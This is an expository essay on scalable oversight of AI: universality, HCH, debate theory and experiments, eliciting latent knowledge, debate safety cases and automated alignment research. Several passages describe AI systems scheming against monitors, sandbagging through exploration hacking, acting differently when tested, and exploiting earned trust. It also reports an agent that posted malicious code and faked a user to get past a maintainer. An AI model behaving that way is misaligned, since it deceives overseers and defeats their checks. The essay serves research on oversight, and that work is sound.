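The equation shows why equal knowledge would make the overseers' ratings safe to train on. Let U(a) and U(b) be the true values of two actions, and suppose training has produced a system that always takes the action its overseers rate higher. It then chooses a over b only when E₁[U(a) − U(b)] is greater than zero. Let X be U(a) − U(b) and let Φ be that inequality. The right-hand side of the equation is then positive, so the left-hand side is too, which means that the engineer also expects a to be better than b. This remains true if the engineer learns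 what the system believes about the two actions. If the painter in Arbital's example knows that the picture is a copy, a critic who dominates the painter already knows it and won't pay for it as an original.

### Resources that grow with the system

No fixed team could dominate every program, because somebody could always write a more elaborate program. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, A[C], where C is the computation to oversee and A[C] is a debate or tree with resources to match it. The family is universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He hoped that a tree with a budget of kn could dominate a tree with a budget of n, for some constant k. If k were 3, overseeing a computation equivalent to 1,000 people's work would take 3,000 people, and overseeing one equivalent to a million people's work would take three million.

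A universal overseer, A[C], would know about any trick that C had reason to expect to work. For example, it would know about a backdoor in a computer design that C proposed, or a predictable flaw in its own reasoning that C relied on. C could still get past it by luck, by acting on an assumption that the overseer considered silly but that turned out to be right. Somebody who tried enough computations would eventually find a lucky one, so Christiano would apply the standard to the whole selection process as well as to the computation it selects.

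Honesty alone doesn't meet this standard. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* considers a shorter definition, under which a system is universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs that could be ascribed to it. A light-sensitive streetlight meets that definition because it shows all the information it has, which is whether it is dark, but it would be useless as an overseer.

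### Learning what a successful program has learned

A program is hardest to understand when it was found by search and nobody knows why it works. Suppose developers try many small programs on records of past poker games and keep the one that best predicts when a player is bluffing. That program deduces its predictions from the rule that this player's eyes twitch during a bluff. Overseers who can see the program and the records can work out whether to believe the rule, and they can split that work.

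Some of them check the rule against 20 past hands and find it was right about 18. Another works out how strongly this supports the rule. If a true rule would be right 90 per cent of the time and a useless one 50 per cent, a true rule is about 1,570 times as likely as a useless one to produce this record. If the overseers gave the rule a 1 per cent chance beforehand, they should now give it about 94 per cent. They can then follow the program's deductions about a new hand and reach the same conclusion. A search through thousands of rules will turn up some that fit 20 hands by chance, so the probability they start with matters a great deal. If they had started at 1 in 10,000, they would reach only about 14 per cent and would need more records.

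Christiano thinks the same method could work for a program that stores information in a less readable form. A program might predict what happens in a room by simulating every atom in it. Such a program may contain a lot of information about the people there, but no statements about them. Overseers would need what he calls a bridging hypothesis, which specifies the arrangements of atoms that correspond to, say, a person telling a lie. He hoped that finding one would not be much harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that predicts what people do must already encode part of the connection between atoms and people.

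His most difficult example forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. The program searches all tables that satisfy certain constraints, picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from the whole table), and uses the corner entry as its forecast. Each row corresponds to some fact about the world, but nobody has labelled the rows, so overseers would have to guess the labels. The program's record is a reason to trust the corner entry, but it is not direct evidence of what the other entries mean. Correct labels would explain both why the numbers satisfy the constraints and why the forecasts come true, so overseers could prefer them to any account that treats these as separate coincidences.

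Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative". He also didn't think overseers could always rely on an argument for why such a method works. That argument may be much longer than the method or much harder to find, and some working methods may have no clear argument for them. He was less worried about an AI system that designs a new way of reasoning for itself. Overseers who understood the designer would know why it expected the design to work, and could begin their evaluation with those reasons.

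### Whether a tree could match Ramanujan

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, often through flashes of insight he couldn't explain. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) asks whether HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could keep up with an AI that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did.

A friend asked Ramanujan to find a house on a street numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, such that the house numbers to its left have the same total as those to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and anyone can check it by adding the numbers on each side, which total 20,706. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction (a number written as fractions nested inside one another) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had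 then asked himself which one. Zhu accepted that people working in explicit steps can verify such results, as mathematicians have done for nearly all of Ramanujan's, but saw no reason to think they could reproduce the intuition behind them.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, answered that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover to find out why it worked, then reason in the same way. Dai thought this possible but doubted that it would take little work. It might require new theory, such as a better account of how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The work of overseeing the prover could then grow much faster than the prover's own work, and a fixed multiple k would no longer be enough. If the work of oversight grew with the square of the prover's, a prover that used 1,000 units would take a million to oversee, and one that used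 a million would take a trillion.

Christiano replied that overseers need only the knowledge contained in a model, which can be much less than a full understanding of how it works. For example, fitting a straight line to data by computer is far easier than designing the line by hand, but the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its users lack. Overseers may also trust an intuition because it has been right before. If the prover's past claims turned out to be true, that record supports its next claim, even if nobody can say where the claim came from.

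A prover's track record is less helpful when the same intuition also suggests facts that nobody can check, and it can mislead when the prover has aims of its own. Such a prover might state only truths until people relied on it and then exploit their trust, so overseers would need to know what was going on inside it. Christiano's reply therefore answers Zhu's question only for an honest Ramanujan.

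### A standard that depends on who applies it

Christiano defines dominance relative to a viewpoint because he had no satisfactory definition of knowledge or justified belief. The viewpoint lets us distinguish a calculation from a lucky guess. Suppose one program calculates a result, and somebody guesses the same result and writes it into another program. Both programs give the same answer, but the engineer has reason to trust only the first.

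An engineer's trust doesn't prove that the overseers know more. Christiano argued that this trust is enough for practical purposes, because people worry about AI due to arguments that something bad will happen, and a method that stops them expecting it has answered those arguments. But an engineer who overestimates the overseers could find dominance where none exists. Checking the equation wouldn't expose this mistake, because both sides use the same engineer's expectations.

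The definition also requires overseers to know everything the engineer knows. Dai objected that if the engineer thinks of a random number and tells nobody, the overseers can't match the engineer's estimate of it, so they fail for a reason that has nothing to do with safety. Dai suggested a weaker condition, that once the engineer has heard the overseers' estimate of X, nothing else about the overseers' or the system's beliefs should change the engineer's mind.

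Christiano found an abstract counterexample, and a case with two eye clinics works the same way. The overseers know each clinic's complication rate, but only the engineer knows which clinic a patient has booked. The overseers can therefore only estimate this patient's risk by mixing the two rates, and the engineer can improve on their estimate by asking them for the booked clinic's rate. The overseers fail the weaker test too, because they don't know which clinic the patient booked.

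For the same reason, engineers at an AI company might correctly conclude, by their own standard, that a system serves its users well, while users with different beliefs reject that conclusion. Christiano thought this was no worse than with any other product. This dependence on beliefs causes more trouble when designers restrict what people in a tree can read, so that nobody can manipulate them with strange inputs. The restriction also stops people from using knowledge that they can apply only to longer or richer material, so the tree may be universal only from the viewpoint of somebody who knows less. Dai asked why anyone should trust a poorer viewpoint than their own. Christiano thought it would still be fairly reassuring to learn that an AI looked safe to somebody who knew little chemistry, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist would foresee. He thought the problem was a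 flaw in the definition that a better one would fix.

*Towards formalizing universality* lists three practical designs. In the first, a person judges a debate between systems trained together with the model under discussion, so that the systems share what the model has learned. In the second, the answering agent of an HCH-like tree is trained together with the model, and the overseer can look up its training examples. In the third, HCH has tools for examining the model's internals. Christiano wrote that none of these was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms, even if HCH or debate was universal in theory. He first studied idealised versions with perfect optimisation, and later worked directly on how to elicit what a model knows.

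### How one line of argument can settle a huge question

The best support for the idealised version comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or other resources different problems require. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 debate paper shows that a judge can settle a question by following a single path through a tree of arguments far too large to read in full.

Its example is counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes between 1 and 1,048,576, an upper limit chosen here because it is 2^20. A judge who can test one number at a time would need about a million tests to confirm the count without a debate, but only one test with a debate.

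Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are 82,026 primes in a range of 1,048,576 numbers. The judge asks how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, which add up to 82,025, so the debater has to lie about at least one half. The opponent says which half is wrong, and the judge asks the debater to split that half in the same way. Each round halves the disputed range, so after 20 rounds it contains a single number. The debater must now be wrong about whether that number is prime, and the judge can check. A debater who told the truth at the start could give true counts in every round, and the opponent would have no winning challenge.

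The judge has added up 20 pairs of counts and tested one number. Ten more rounds would cover a range of more than a billion numbers. A tree of people doing the same count would also be 20 levels deep, but someone would have to answer at each of its million leaves. Debate can skip almost all of them because each debater has a reason to lead the judge to the other's mistake.

Irving and colleagues extend this to other problems by treating a debate as a game. Let H be a judge who gives a quick yes or no about a question q. If one system supplies an answer x for the judge to check, the judge can settle whether H(q, x) is yes for some x. If an opponent can then reply with y, the judge can settle whether there is some x for which H(q, x, y) is yes for every y. Each further exchange adds another "some" or "every" and lets the judge settle harder questions. When the number of exchanges can grow as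 a fixed power of the length of the question, debates can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. In theory, the tree behind HCH and amplification can solve the same class of problems with a recursion of similar depth.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. In the example, the opponent has to know the correct count for each half to say which is wrong, and the argument can fail when debaters can't find the flaws in each other's claims. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it to show that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what a debate can establish.

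Human judges would have to accept some steps without understanding the terms in them. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof that uses "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". Suppose the debaters agree that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who has never met either term can still conclude that the object is unique. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they treat it as an open question whether people can judge such disputes well enough for honest debaters to win.

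Some disputes are harder to split into parts than a count. When several weak pieces of evidence together support a conclusion, one debater can summarise them and the other can attack the summary, but the paper guarantees a good result only when the pieces combine simply, as numbers do in addition. Simulations with random events are also difficult, because a debater could choose the random events so that every step looked plausible but the final outcome was extremely unlikely. An opponent who checked the steps one by one would find nothing wrong.

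### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

AI systems in 2018 could not hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One claimed the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only those few pixels. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits seemed more likely.

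The judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels without debate, while the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time when the six pixels were chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The test was fairly hard on the honest debater, who had to beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game, to get credit for a picture.

The honest side won much less often when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit and could win if the judge chose any wrong answer. It then won only 74.4 per cent of games with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. This fits the theory, in which stating a claim in advance limits how much a debate has to cover. But the experiment involved no human judges and hardly any argument. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they could see the picture, and everything they could show was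 true. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an adversary can select useful evidence for a weak judge, but it provides little evidence about whether people can follow a superhuman argument.

### Optimisation inside the tree

Even a tree that understood everything might not act on what its members want. In the 2018 exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky compared Christiano's proposal to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The room may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Similarly, kind people who each do a small piece of a calculation can't make the result kind if none of them knows what the calculation is for.

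Yudkowsky asked how people who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He could see how they might blindly follow the instructions of an AGI that understood the method, but then their good intentions would not affect what the AGI did.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument didn't assume they did. He thought bad aims came from specific optimisation pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any, and repeat. He accepted that a badly run tree could introduce harmful optimisation. Yudkowsky expected that if people in the tree rated proposals and the tree searched for whatever they rated highest, the search would find proposals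 that manipulated them. Christiano replied that this would put them "back to square one".

The tree's safety therefore depends on how its overseers reach their understanding. To label the rows of the stock-market table, for example, they have to search through many possible labellings, and a large enough search could itself be the kind of optimisation that Christiano wants to exclude. In 2019 he proposed using the tree to check its own reasoning. Overseers in a further set of trees would look for the best argument that a piece of reasoning was harmful, and discard the reasoning if they judged the argument right.

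Taking a majority vote of three checks would make errors much rarer if the checks failed independently. If each check had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being corrupted, at least two would fail about 3 times in 10 billion. But copies of the same person are likely to fall for the same input, in which case the second and third checks add little.

Christiano thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people can divide intellectual work so that each part is safe and the whole is still capable. He expected people who each had only a short time to reach good enough answers eventually, while Yudkowsky doubted that a system of people of slightly below average intelligence, each living for one day, would even invent the wheel. Machine learning in 2018 was far from inventing new algorithms, so they couldn't test the example of Hessian-free optimisation directly. Christiano proposed finding simpler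 tasks on which their intuitions differed and running experiments on those.

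## Proposals that ask less of human reasoning

Several researchers have looked for plans that could work even if no tree of people could learn everything a superintelligence knows. The plans reduce how much people have to understand or delay when they have to understand it, though critics doubt that either is enough.

### Small gaps between one system and the next

In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that people dealing with an arbitrarily capable AI would lose, but he was optimistic because they wouldn't have to start with one. Before trying to build an "aligned AI with IQ 200", he argued, they can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it to help with the next. Developers train models through many small adjustments, so capability should rise almost continuously. Christiano wanted them to maintain alignment as an "inductive invariant", a property that the first system has and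 every later step preserves.

Christiano's plan tries to avoid the situation that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton likened supervising a superintelligence to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The plan would put a long line of people between the child and the adult, each slightly older than the last and supervising the next. The child would never have to judge the adult, but would depend on everyone in between.

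In *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) also argue that developers can close moderate gaps in capability without perfect supervision. They compare this to teaching multiplication to a student who already knows addition. They don't expect it to work across a very large gap, and their case for aligning superintelligence assumes that the method keeps working beyond the range anyone has tested.

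Smaller gaps also mean more steps, and each step can fail. Suppose developers take 10 steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of losing alignment without anyone noticing. Their chance of getting through all 10 is about 60 per cent. If they take 20 steps instead, and this halves the risk of each, their chance is still about 60 per cent. If the risk of each of the 20 steps falls to 1 per cent, their chance rises to about 82 per cent. Smaller steps therefore help only if they reduce the risk per step by a larger factor than they increase the number of steps.

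Developers also have to preserve their ability to judge the next system. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI agent will do alignment research, its developers must expect to be able to assess that research, as well as know that the agent has no hidden aim, because they will rely on the research when they judge the agent's successor.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification, guessed that Yudkowsky would reply to Christiano that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be a great help, but developers are unlikely to have one. In this imagined reply, even a much weaker aligned helper might have to come from a learning process powerful enough to produce something with its own aims, and somebody less careful might build the more capable system directly while others worked through the sequence. Christiano answered that the first helper would be a subhuman AI much like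 those that already existed, so anyone who thought this step impossible should say what current systems couldn't do.

AI systems have since become useful research assistants, which supports Christiano on that point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned", but was still very worried about future ones. If he is right, developers may have a good enough first helper and still lack a reason to expect alignment to last through the later steps.

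The plan is compatible with Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle as long as every helper is aligned. If a misaligned system gets through, people have to work against it with help from aligned systems that are at least one step less capable.

Christiano now expects a less gradual transition. In an interview, he worried that AI was automating more and more of AI development, and he saw "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Capability may still rise in small steps during training, but if a new generation arrives every few weeks, people have only that long to check each one.

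### Settings in which single errors are tolerable

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs covered an agent doing research inside an AI company, in an offline data centre. Developers send the agent a question that would take people one or two weeks to research, let it run for about 12 hours, collect something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The team excluded questions that involve value judgements and assumed that the agent was not extremely superhuman.

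A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training through debate has brought the agent close to equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε.
3. The share stays below ε in use, because developers keep judging the agent's answers and actions through debate and retraining it on the results.
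4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε, the fraction that are bad, is 1 in 1,000, so about 10 of them are bad. Nobody knows which errors the judges will miss, so the team assumes the bad actions are the ones a highly competent schemer would choose to do the most harm. If slipping a false result into the paper takes 50 bad actions, the agent will probably not manage it, but if it takes only one, the safety case fails. The developers would also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed them all.

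Testing whether the agent's answers are correct is harder, since people need debate because they can't check them. The team instead imagined a process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges to rule on each line of dispute. This process would take far too much computation to run, but the team hypothesised that it would usually reach the truth, and hoped to prove that debate gives almost the same results.

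Even the imagined process might go wrong. Some truths may be knowable only through long experience with examples, which is hard to turn into a chain of arguments. A debater might also defend a falsehood by using a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, if no judge sees both branches. Debate only approximates this process, so small errors in the probabilities along the way must not change the conclusion.

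The team didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. Its protocol would have to avoid obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. It would also need judges without large systematic errors, which the team expected to be among the hardest requirements. Another gap was exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never rewards it. For example, a debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Developers would need evidence that this wasn't happening, and the team had only early ideas about how to get it.

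In its setting, the proposal does not require people to catch every error. The offline data centre is meant to exclude the unrecoverable mistakes that led Yudkowsky to demand near-certainty. The team acknowledged that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. One bad action by such a system could do the damage before any retraining, and the system might behave well until it had that opportunity. The team hoped to extend the method by holding debates about possible actions before the system took them.

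It also expressed hope that early AGI could do essential alignment research under these conditions. That use could make the stakes high again, because a misleading paper that does little harm by itself could do a great deal if a company relied on it when deciding whether to release a more capable system.

### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the paper as the company's public alignment agenda. Part of the plan is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people identify the reasons behind an output, for example by having two copies of a model debate. If people make systematic mistakes even on simple questions, developers could try to model those mistakes and correct for them.

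This requires less reasoning from each person, but hardly less from the overseers as a whole. If people and their AI helpers could identify all the reasons behind an output, they would know almost as much as the system that produced it.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the method seems to assume alignment throughout, for instance that debaters try to get at the truth. One of the paper's authors replied that debaters don't need that goal, because the game is set up so that honesty wins. Theorems about such games come close to showing this, but they often prove only that honesty is a winning strategy, not that it is the only one. Training also may not find the best strategy.

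The reader also worried about the paper's suggestion to use the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the new one. The reader expected each generation to be no better aligned than the one before. The author thought alignment could improve or worsen, since a more capable model may be better at finding situations in which a model would misbehave, and developers can train its successor on those.

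Agents raise a further problem, because they act over a long period and don't submit a complete plan for approval. The author answered that developers can hold the debate after the agent has acted. This works for training and for auditing a system in use, but an audit may find a harmful action only after it has happened.

They also disagreed about what to do if the method fails. The reader expected a sufficiently capable system to fool the lightweight monitors doing the first round of checks. The author replied that people could object to any approach on the grounds that it might fail and the AI might then evade every other defence, and was not trying to answer that objection. Yudkowsky's principle that designers should build a system that would still be safe if the defences around it failed is meant to address this problem. Amplified oversight might produce such a system by rewarding the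 right behaviour in training. If it doesn't, people again have to detect what a more capable system is hiding.

### Asking a system what it knows

A system may know that its plan is dangerous, in which case overseers could try to extract that knowledge instead of working it out themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano, described this problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible action, and people choose actions for which the predicted picture shows the diamond safe. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the predicted picture would still look perfect, but the AI might know that the diamond was gone.

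Developers could train an additional part of the AI, called a reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that uses the AI's internal information about the diamond would get all of these right, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers would differ only when the camera fools people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

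ARC wanted a training method that would produce the first kind of reporter even in the worst case. It found counterexamples to its own proposals and offered prizes for new proposals in 2022, but nobody produced a complete solution. ARC then turned to formal explanations of how neural networks behave, partly hoping to detect when a model gives a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason.

A solution would come closer than the other proposals to removing the need to out-reason an AGI, because people would only have to ask the right question and understand the answer. That is easy with a diamond, but harder with a new protein whose dangers nobody has thought to ask about. Wentworth's clients are in the same position. Soares was not optimistic about understanding an AGI's thinking with tools that people trust because they worked on earlier cases. An AGI that can tell when it is being tested may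 behave differently when it isn't.

Weak-to-strong generalisation requires still less of overseers. A weaker model labels examples to train a stronger one, which then labels examples for an even stronger one. Kim and colleagues explain that the labels are meant to draw out what the stronger model learned in its original training, so they needn't teach it everything. Some labels can be wrong if the stronger model still infers what they were meant to teach. But it may instead learn to reproduce the weaker model's mistakes, just as ARC's reporter may learn to output what people would believe.

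Irving is wary of relying on models to generalise as their developers intend. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, he recalled working on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind had trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the developers also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Irving accepted that more capable models may generalise better, but thought AI companies were relying on this too much. He expects a "phase shift" once AI passes human level and people no longer understand what it is doing, and none of the companies' evidence comes from beyond that point.

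### Handing alignment research to AI

AI companies could also use AI to solve alignment. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues examine, developers begin with an agent that isn't scheming, meaning it isn't secretly pursuing its own aim. People and that agent gather evidence about the next agent and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either. If the probability is high enough, the new agent joins the research and helps assess its successor. People do less at each stage, until their role resembles that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

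The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assessed this idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* in April 2025. He had joined Anthropic by the time he gave the talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he spoke only for himself. Automated alignment research is still an important part of his overall approach, which he develops in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025).

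Carlsmith writes that people can evaluate AI research by examining the work itself, perhaps with AI help, or by examining the process that produced it, such as how developers trained the AI and whether they have reason to trust it. Most real evaluation combines the two. He thinks it is an open question how far AI can help people judge the work itself. For example, he thinks it would be hard to help average workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, evaluate new research in string theory.

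Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research before conceptual research, which could help here. AI researchers could test oversight methods, study how models generalise, and look for ways to detect scheming. Much of this work produces results people can measure, such as how many planted errors an oversight method finds. Someone still has to decide whether finding planted errors is good evidence that a method will find the errors a capable system makes or hides.

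Bowkis and colleagues identify three ways the plan could fail. The first agent might be scheming and sabotage the research, or people and AI might fail to find a solution and know it. They concentrate on the third, in which everyone honestly believes that a flawed solution works. Other sciences recover from such mistakes. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium they thought carried light, after experiments in 1887 and the theory of relativity in 1905. But a company that makes a similar mistake about alignment may release a misaligned system before anyone discovers the error.

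AI agents doing research can also make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent might save a test as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Since training on human approval won't remove such errors, developers would have to train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, or improve people's judgement through scalable oversight, for instance by splitting the task. The plan therefore still depends on generalisation or on splitting hard questions well enough.

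Early evidence that oversight methods can check safety research is weak. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026), debate did little or nothing to help AI judges detect sabotage. Dividing the search among many agents raised the judges' score by about 0.09, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that gain was within noise.

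If people could identify an AI that was honest and better at research than they were, they might never need to out-reason it, because it would explain its work as well as it could and admit what it didn't know. But they would have to identify it with the methods they already had, before handing the research over to it.

### Where the main advocates stand in late 2026

Christiano, who again heads ARC and recently joined OpenAI's board, has become much more alarmed. Field reports that at the Hinton Lectures he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next three years was high. He and Hinton described training on human ratings as a "temporary band-aid" and reliance on human evaluators as a glaring vulnerability. Christiano cited a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, during a UK AI Security Institute evaluation. When a human maintainer got in its way, it created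 a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour in response.

In the interview published the same month, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. He thought better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as being that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI, which is a version of handing over alignment research with little time to check the results. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic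 progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that found its models going wrong could no longer slow down safely.

Irving left the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 to help found Resolution, a non-profit that works on aligning superintelligence. In its launch statement, Resolution said AI companies' experiments were unlikely to provide confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. It is betting on a mix of theory and experiments, and accepts that every one of its bets could fail.

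On 80,000 Hours, Irving described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as different mixtures of scalable oversight, close monitoring and training a good character into the model. He thought such a mixture could work but knew of no strong argument that it would. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," he said of scalable oversight. When current models debate, their accuracy falls after a few turns, so experiments with them show little about long debates between superintelligences.

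Character training is the part of these plans closest to the non-adversarial principle, because it is meant to produce a system with no inclination to mislead anyone. According to Irving, Anthropic mostly explains broad values to its models and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Both companies hope that a model with good character will help supervise stronger versions of itself. Irving observed that a perfectly good superintelligence could probably supervise its own earlier versions safely, but in training the earlier versions have to supervise the later ones.

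OpenAI has published less about its overall plan. In 2025, Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI beyond the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. It also found no named successor to Superalignment, the team OpenAI had created to align superintelligence. Google DeepMind had teams for both amplified oversight and automated alignment research.

Irving and Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky says that aligning superintelligence is probably beyond current human institutions, and Irving signals strong disagreement. But Irving does not think companies should continue at their present speed while researchers find out who is right. He said on 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now.

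## How good at splitting problems people would have to be

Plans that give overseers AI helpers still need someone to split hard questions or to check how an AI system has split them. These are different skills. In a discussion under Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah separated them by defining two versions of the assumption behind factorised oversight.

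### Finding a split and checking one

Strong factored cognition is the claim that, for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.

Weak factored cognition holds that, for any question with a correct answer, a person can check some tree of subquestions and subanswers that supports that answer. At each leaf, the person can verify the answer directly. At every other node, they can verify the answer assuming the subanswers are correct. They never accept a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct.

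Suppose somebody who has never seen a proof has to say whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. Few people would think to ask whether they could use any finite list of primes to find a prime that isn't on it. But if somebody else supplies that question, the rest is easy to check. Multiplying all the primes on the list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. For 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A person who can follow this argument but couldn't have found it satisfies only the weak version for this question. With unlimited time, the difference between the weak and strong versions might disappear, since the person could search through possible trees until they found one they could verify. Shah noted that whether this counts depends on how much computation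 one allows.

HCH and iterated amplification need the strong version, because people in both have to choose the subquestions and combine the answers. If a model chose the subquestions, people would only have to recognise good splits, but they would depend on the model to propose them.

Debate needs only the weak version, but it also needs debaters who can find the whole tree. An honest debater who has this tree can answer every challenge until the dispute reaches a leaf, as in the debate about counting primes. Shah argued that honesty therefore always wins if the tree is finite and the debate can last as long as necessary. A real debate has a time limit, so it needs every question to have a tree with no more than some fixed number of levels, and Shah thought that presumably not every question does.

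Training may also fail to produce debaters who can find the tree. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and must learn this from the verdicts. It identifies problems that two opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, although two cooperating debaters could after a fixed number of mistakes. The weak version therefore reduces the demands on people only by relying heavily on the AI systems and their training.

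### What a person in the tree has to do

For the strong version to hold throughout a tree, six things have to be true:

- A correct split exists for every question that a person can't answer directly.
- A person with little time and context can find it.
- The person notices when they have not found a good split.
- The subanswers combine without losing anything that matters.
- The splitting ends at questions that people can answer directly.
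- No message in the tree corrupts the people who read it.

Some skills may be impossible to split correctly. Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification* gives the example, suggested by Wei Dai, of a person who learned to translate by seeing many French phrases with their English equivalents. This person may be able to use that knowledge only by translating, so they can't divide the work among people who each see a few words. Christiano proposed splitting such tasks anyway and accepting worse translations. After enough rounds of splitting, nobody in the tree might know French, and the best they could do would be to recommend a dictionary. People who look up one word at a time might not notice that a sentence is ambiguous. Christiano hoped that a large enough group could still become arbitrarily capable by learning from its surroundings, including from human experts, but he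 left open whether it would get stuck.

A person with fifteen minutes may not find a good way to split a problem, even if one exists. People often discover the right question by working on the wrong ones first. Someone choosing between eye surgery and glasses might compare prices for an hour before realising that glasses only bother them when they play football, and then ask about contact lenses. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding of a problem by 20 per cent, because it also suggests a better question to ask next. After 10 answers they understand about 6 times as much as they did at the start, and after 50 about 9,000 times as much. These numbers are invented, but growth like this could let somebody who thinks for a year reach questions that nobody would reach in fifteen minutes, even with perfect answers to every subquestion. The person with fifteen minutes could use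 the tree to choose their next question, but choosing well may take as much insight as the original problem, and they would first have to write down everything they had worked out so far.

A person who can't find a good way to split a problem does little harm by admitting it, but a bad split that looks good is more dangerous. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a study in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Everyone working on the subtasks can answer correctly without noticing that they no longer address the original question.

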